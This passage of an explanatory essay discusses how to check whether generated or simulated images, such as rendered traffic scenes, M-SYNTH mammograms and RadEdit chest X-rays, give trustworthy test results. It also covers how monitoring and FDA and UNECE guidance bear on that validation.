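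A test of pedestrian detectors has predictive validity if detectors that score well on it miss few pedestrians on real roads. Users care about this kind of validity most, but evidence for it is the rarest. The comparisons by Fokkinga and colleagues, by Borsukiewicz and colleagues for faces, and by Westerhoff and colleagues for sticky notes all check generated images only against collected photographs.

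ImageNet illustrates the problem of independence. When Volkov and colleagues corrected its labels, the score of EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, stayed at about 91 percent, while that of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's general-purpose model, rose from 72.5 to 77.6. On the 2,763 photographs with a single correct label that differs from the original, GPT-5.4 scored 46 percent and EVA-02 scored 36, although EVA-02 is far ahead overall. Some of EVA-02's lead therefore seems to come from having learned ImageNet's labelling habits, including its mistakes. The corrected labels may favour GPT-5.4 a little, because the annotators could see suggestions from similar models. Still, a generated set that perfectly matched the original ImageNet scores would reproduce those labelling habits too.

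### When there are no photographs

Testers often generate images because they lack photographs, but they need photographs to show that the generated test is trustworthy. If they had enough photographs, they wouldn't need the generated test. Fokkinga and colleagues tried to validate rendered traffic without labelled real images and concluded that no method for doing so had yet been found.

Medicine has many such cases, because a hospital can't give patients a disease or extra radiation to complete a test set. The main approaches are to simulate images and to edit real ones. In 2023, Sizikova and colleagues at the FDA released M-SYNTH, a set of simulated mammograms. Their program builds digital breasts with four levels of density, places a tumour in some of them, and computes the path of the X-rays at several doses. In the same year, Pérez-García and colleagues presented RadEdit, which uses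 a diffusion model to edit real chest X-rays. One use is to test whether a classifier has confused a disease with its treatment. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a tube in the chest to drain the air, so a classifier may respond to the tube. RadEdit removes the signs of the collapsed lung and leaves the tube. It protects the tube with a mask, because an ordinary editing model may have learned the same association and could remove both.

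In both cases, a generated image can look lifelike even if the test is wrong. Medical researchers don't check generated images consistently, even for simpler purposes. Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez (2026) reviewed 160 studies that used generated medical images, mainly to train models. Only 50 included an assessment by human readers, 101 reported an automatic measure of image quality, and 60 had a low overall risk of bias.

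### Extrapolating from conditions with photographs

A tester can validate the generator on cases where both real and generated images exist, then assume that it remains accurate for cases slightly beyond those. The simulation software behind M-SYNTH has passed a test of this kind. In 2018, Badano and colleagues at the FDA used it to repeat a comparison of ordinary mammography with a newer method that takes X-rays from several angles. They used 2,986 digital patients and replaced the radiologists with a computer program. The newer method performed better, as it had in a trial with real women.

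This supports using the software to compare those two methods. Using it to predict how a neural network performs at a quarter of the normal dose requires much more extrapolation. For example, the detector's electronic noise makes up a larger part of the image at low doses, and an error in simulating that noise might be invisible at the normal dose.

A tester can find out how risky extrapolation is by setting aside the photographs of one condition and predicting the detectors' scores on them. For a small trial at the Eindhoven intersection, suppose Fokkinga and colleagues had photographed it only on dry days, rainy days and dry nights, and wanted to use the renderings to predict the scores on rainy nights. The natural method is to assume that rain changes the gap between photographs and renderings by the same amount at night as by day. The large detector scored higher on the photographs than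 on the renderings, by 0.06 for dry days, 0.07 for rainy days and 0.20 for dry nights. Rain added 0.01 to the gap by day, so the expected gap on a rainy night is 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21.

| Score on rainy nights | Small detector | Large detector |
|---|---|---|
| Renderings | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Renderings plus the expected gap | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Photographs | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The extrapolation fails for both detectors. For the large one, it is much worse than no correction, because darkness and rain interact in the photographs but not in the renderings. This is only one intersection, but rain and darkness are common, and the prediction went only one step beyond the available photographs.

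Extrapolation is safer when the tested conditions surround the untested one. If the generator is accurate at full dose and at a quarter dose, it is probably accurate at half dose. Extrapolation is also safer when the generator computes the effect from known physics, as M-SYNTH does for X-rays, instead of learning it from example images. There is no particular reason to expect a diffusion model to correctly render a condition that was missing from its training images.

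### Checking expected patterns

Even without photographs, testers usually have some idea how results should change. Dense breast tissue hides tumours, so a model should miss more of them in dense breasts. It should also find dense tumours more easily than faint ones. Sizikova and colleagues found both patterns in M-SYNTH. Fokkinga and colleagues tried a similar check on rendered traffic, using the relation between a detector's confidence and a vehicle's distance.

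The check is easy and worth making because a missing pattern probably means a serious fault in the generator, the labels or the model. Finding the expected pattern is weaker evidence, since almost any simulation in which dense tissue blocks more X-rays will make tumours harder to see in dense breasts. The drop in accuracy could still be 5 points in the simulation and 25 in patients, because the check covers the direction of a trend but not its size.

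Checking a simulation against expectations also doesn't help when a result is surprising, which is when a tester most needs help. In M-SYNTH, accuracy fell at low doses, as expected, but the best results came at doses somewhat below the recommended one. This might be a useful discovery, since it would mean less radiation for patients, or it might be a quirk of the simulated detector or the network. The check can't distinguish between these possibilities, because nobody had a firm expectation. The same limit applies to statistical comparisons such as Virginia Tech's topological tool for mammograms, which needs patient data to define normal structure.

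### Finding or staging a few real cases

When there are no real photographs to compare with generated images, it is often because nobody has collected them. RadEdit's edited X-rays show a chest tube alongside a healthy-looking lung. Hospitals see this combination regularly, because the tube stays in for a while after the lung has expanded again. A hospital could search its archive for 50 such X-rays and check whether a classifier that failed on the edited images also fails on the real ones.

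A small sample can confirm a failure more easily than it can rule one out. A classifier that is wrong on 30 of 50 real cases clearly has a problem, but one that is right on all 50 could still have a true error rate of nearly 6 percent. In general, if a classifier makes no errors on n cases, its true error rate could be as high as about 3/n at 95 percent confidence, so ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes about 300 cases without an error.

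For mammograms at unusual doses, engineers can scan a phantom, an object made of materials that absorb X-rays as tissue does, and compare the scan with a simulated image of the same phantom. This tests the simulated physics very well, but it barely tests the simulated anatomy because a plastic phantom lacks the variety of real breasts.

Staging ordinary scenes is fairly cheap. At the pay and speed that Barbu and colleagues report, wages for all 95,824 pictures collected for ObjectNet came to about $24,000, not counting fees and checking. A few hundred photographs of one unusual situation would cost very little by comparison. But about half of the ObjectNet pictures were unusable, and staged scenes lack whatever the organisers didn't think to include.

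### Watching the model after release

Real use eventually provides the pictures missing from the photo collection. Before anyone depends on the model, a developer can run it in real use, recording its outputs without acting on them, and compare the results with those from the generated test.

Measuring a model's accuracy in real use is difficult because the images don't come with correct answers. Suppose a model reads 100,000 mammograms, 600 of them with cancer, and misses 120 (again invented numbers). Doctors follow up the scans that the model flags, so the developer soon learns about the false alarms and the 480 cancers it found. Most of the 120 missed cancers are discovered months or years later, if at all. Early monitoring data would therefore make the model look almost perfect at finding cancer. To avoid this, doctors have to examine a random sample of the scans that the model did not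 flag. The sample has to be large, because only two or three out of 2,000 unflagged scans would contain a missed cancer.

Rare conditions take even longer to check. If 1 scan in 10,000 shows the situation that a generated set was made to test, 100,000 scans contain about ten examples. With so few, monitoring can reveal a very high failure rate but can't confirm a low one.

### What regulators require

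Official frameworks treat the credibility of simulated evidence as something to argue case by case. Two of the most relevant are the FDA's 2023 guidance on computational models in medical device submissions and the guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts international negotiations on vehicle rules, for validating automated driving.

Under the FDA guidance, a manufacturer first states the question the model is meant to help answer and exactly how the model will be used. The manufacturer then assesses the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. A simulation that supports a clinical trial needs less evidence than one that replaces the trial. Next, the manufacturer sets goals for the model's credibility, gathers evidence, and explains whether it is adequate for the intended use.

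The guidance recognises several kinds of evidence, including comparisons with bench tests and with patients. Simulated and real patients can also be compared only as groups, or a model can be shown to reproduce known behaviour that nobody built into it. These kinds of evidence correspond fairly closely to phantoms, unmatched image sets and expected patterns. But the guidance covers models based on physics or other known mechanisms and excludes stand-alone machine learning, so its logic fits simulated X-rays like those in M-SYNTH much better than images from a diffusion model like the one in RadEdit.

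The UNECE guidelines list five properties of a credible simulation: capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. Manufacturers have to document their simulation's assumptions and limitations, show that the software works as intended, and compare its results with physical tests. This includes the parts that imitate sensors, such as cameras. Manufacturers also have to estimate the uncertainty of the results.

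Neither framework sets a numerical threshold for how closely simulated results must match real ones. The UNECE guidelines leave it to the manufacturer to justify why a difference is acceptable for the test's purpose, and the FDA guidance ties the required accuracy to the risk. This is reasonable, since a 5-point error matters much more for an emergency brake than for a parking aid. But it lets a manufacturer choose a generous margin, and an assessor has to know enough about the application to reject it. Rejecting it would be easier if manufacturers had to submit the margin before running the comparison.
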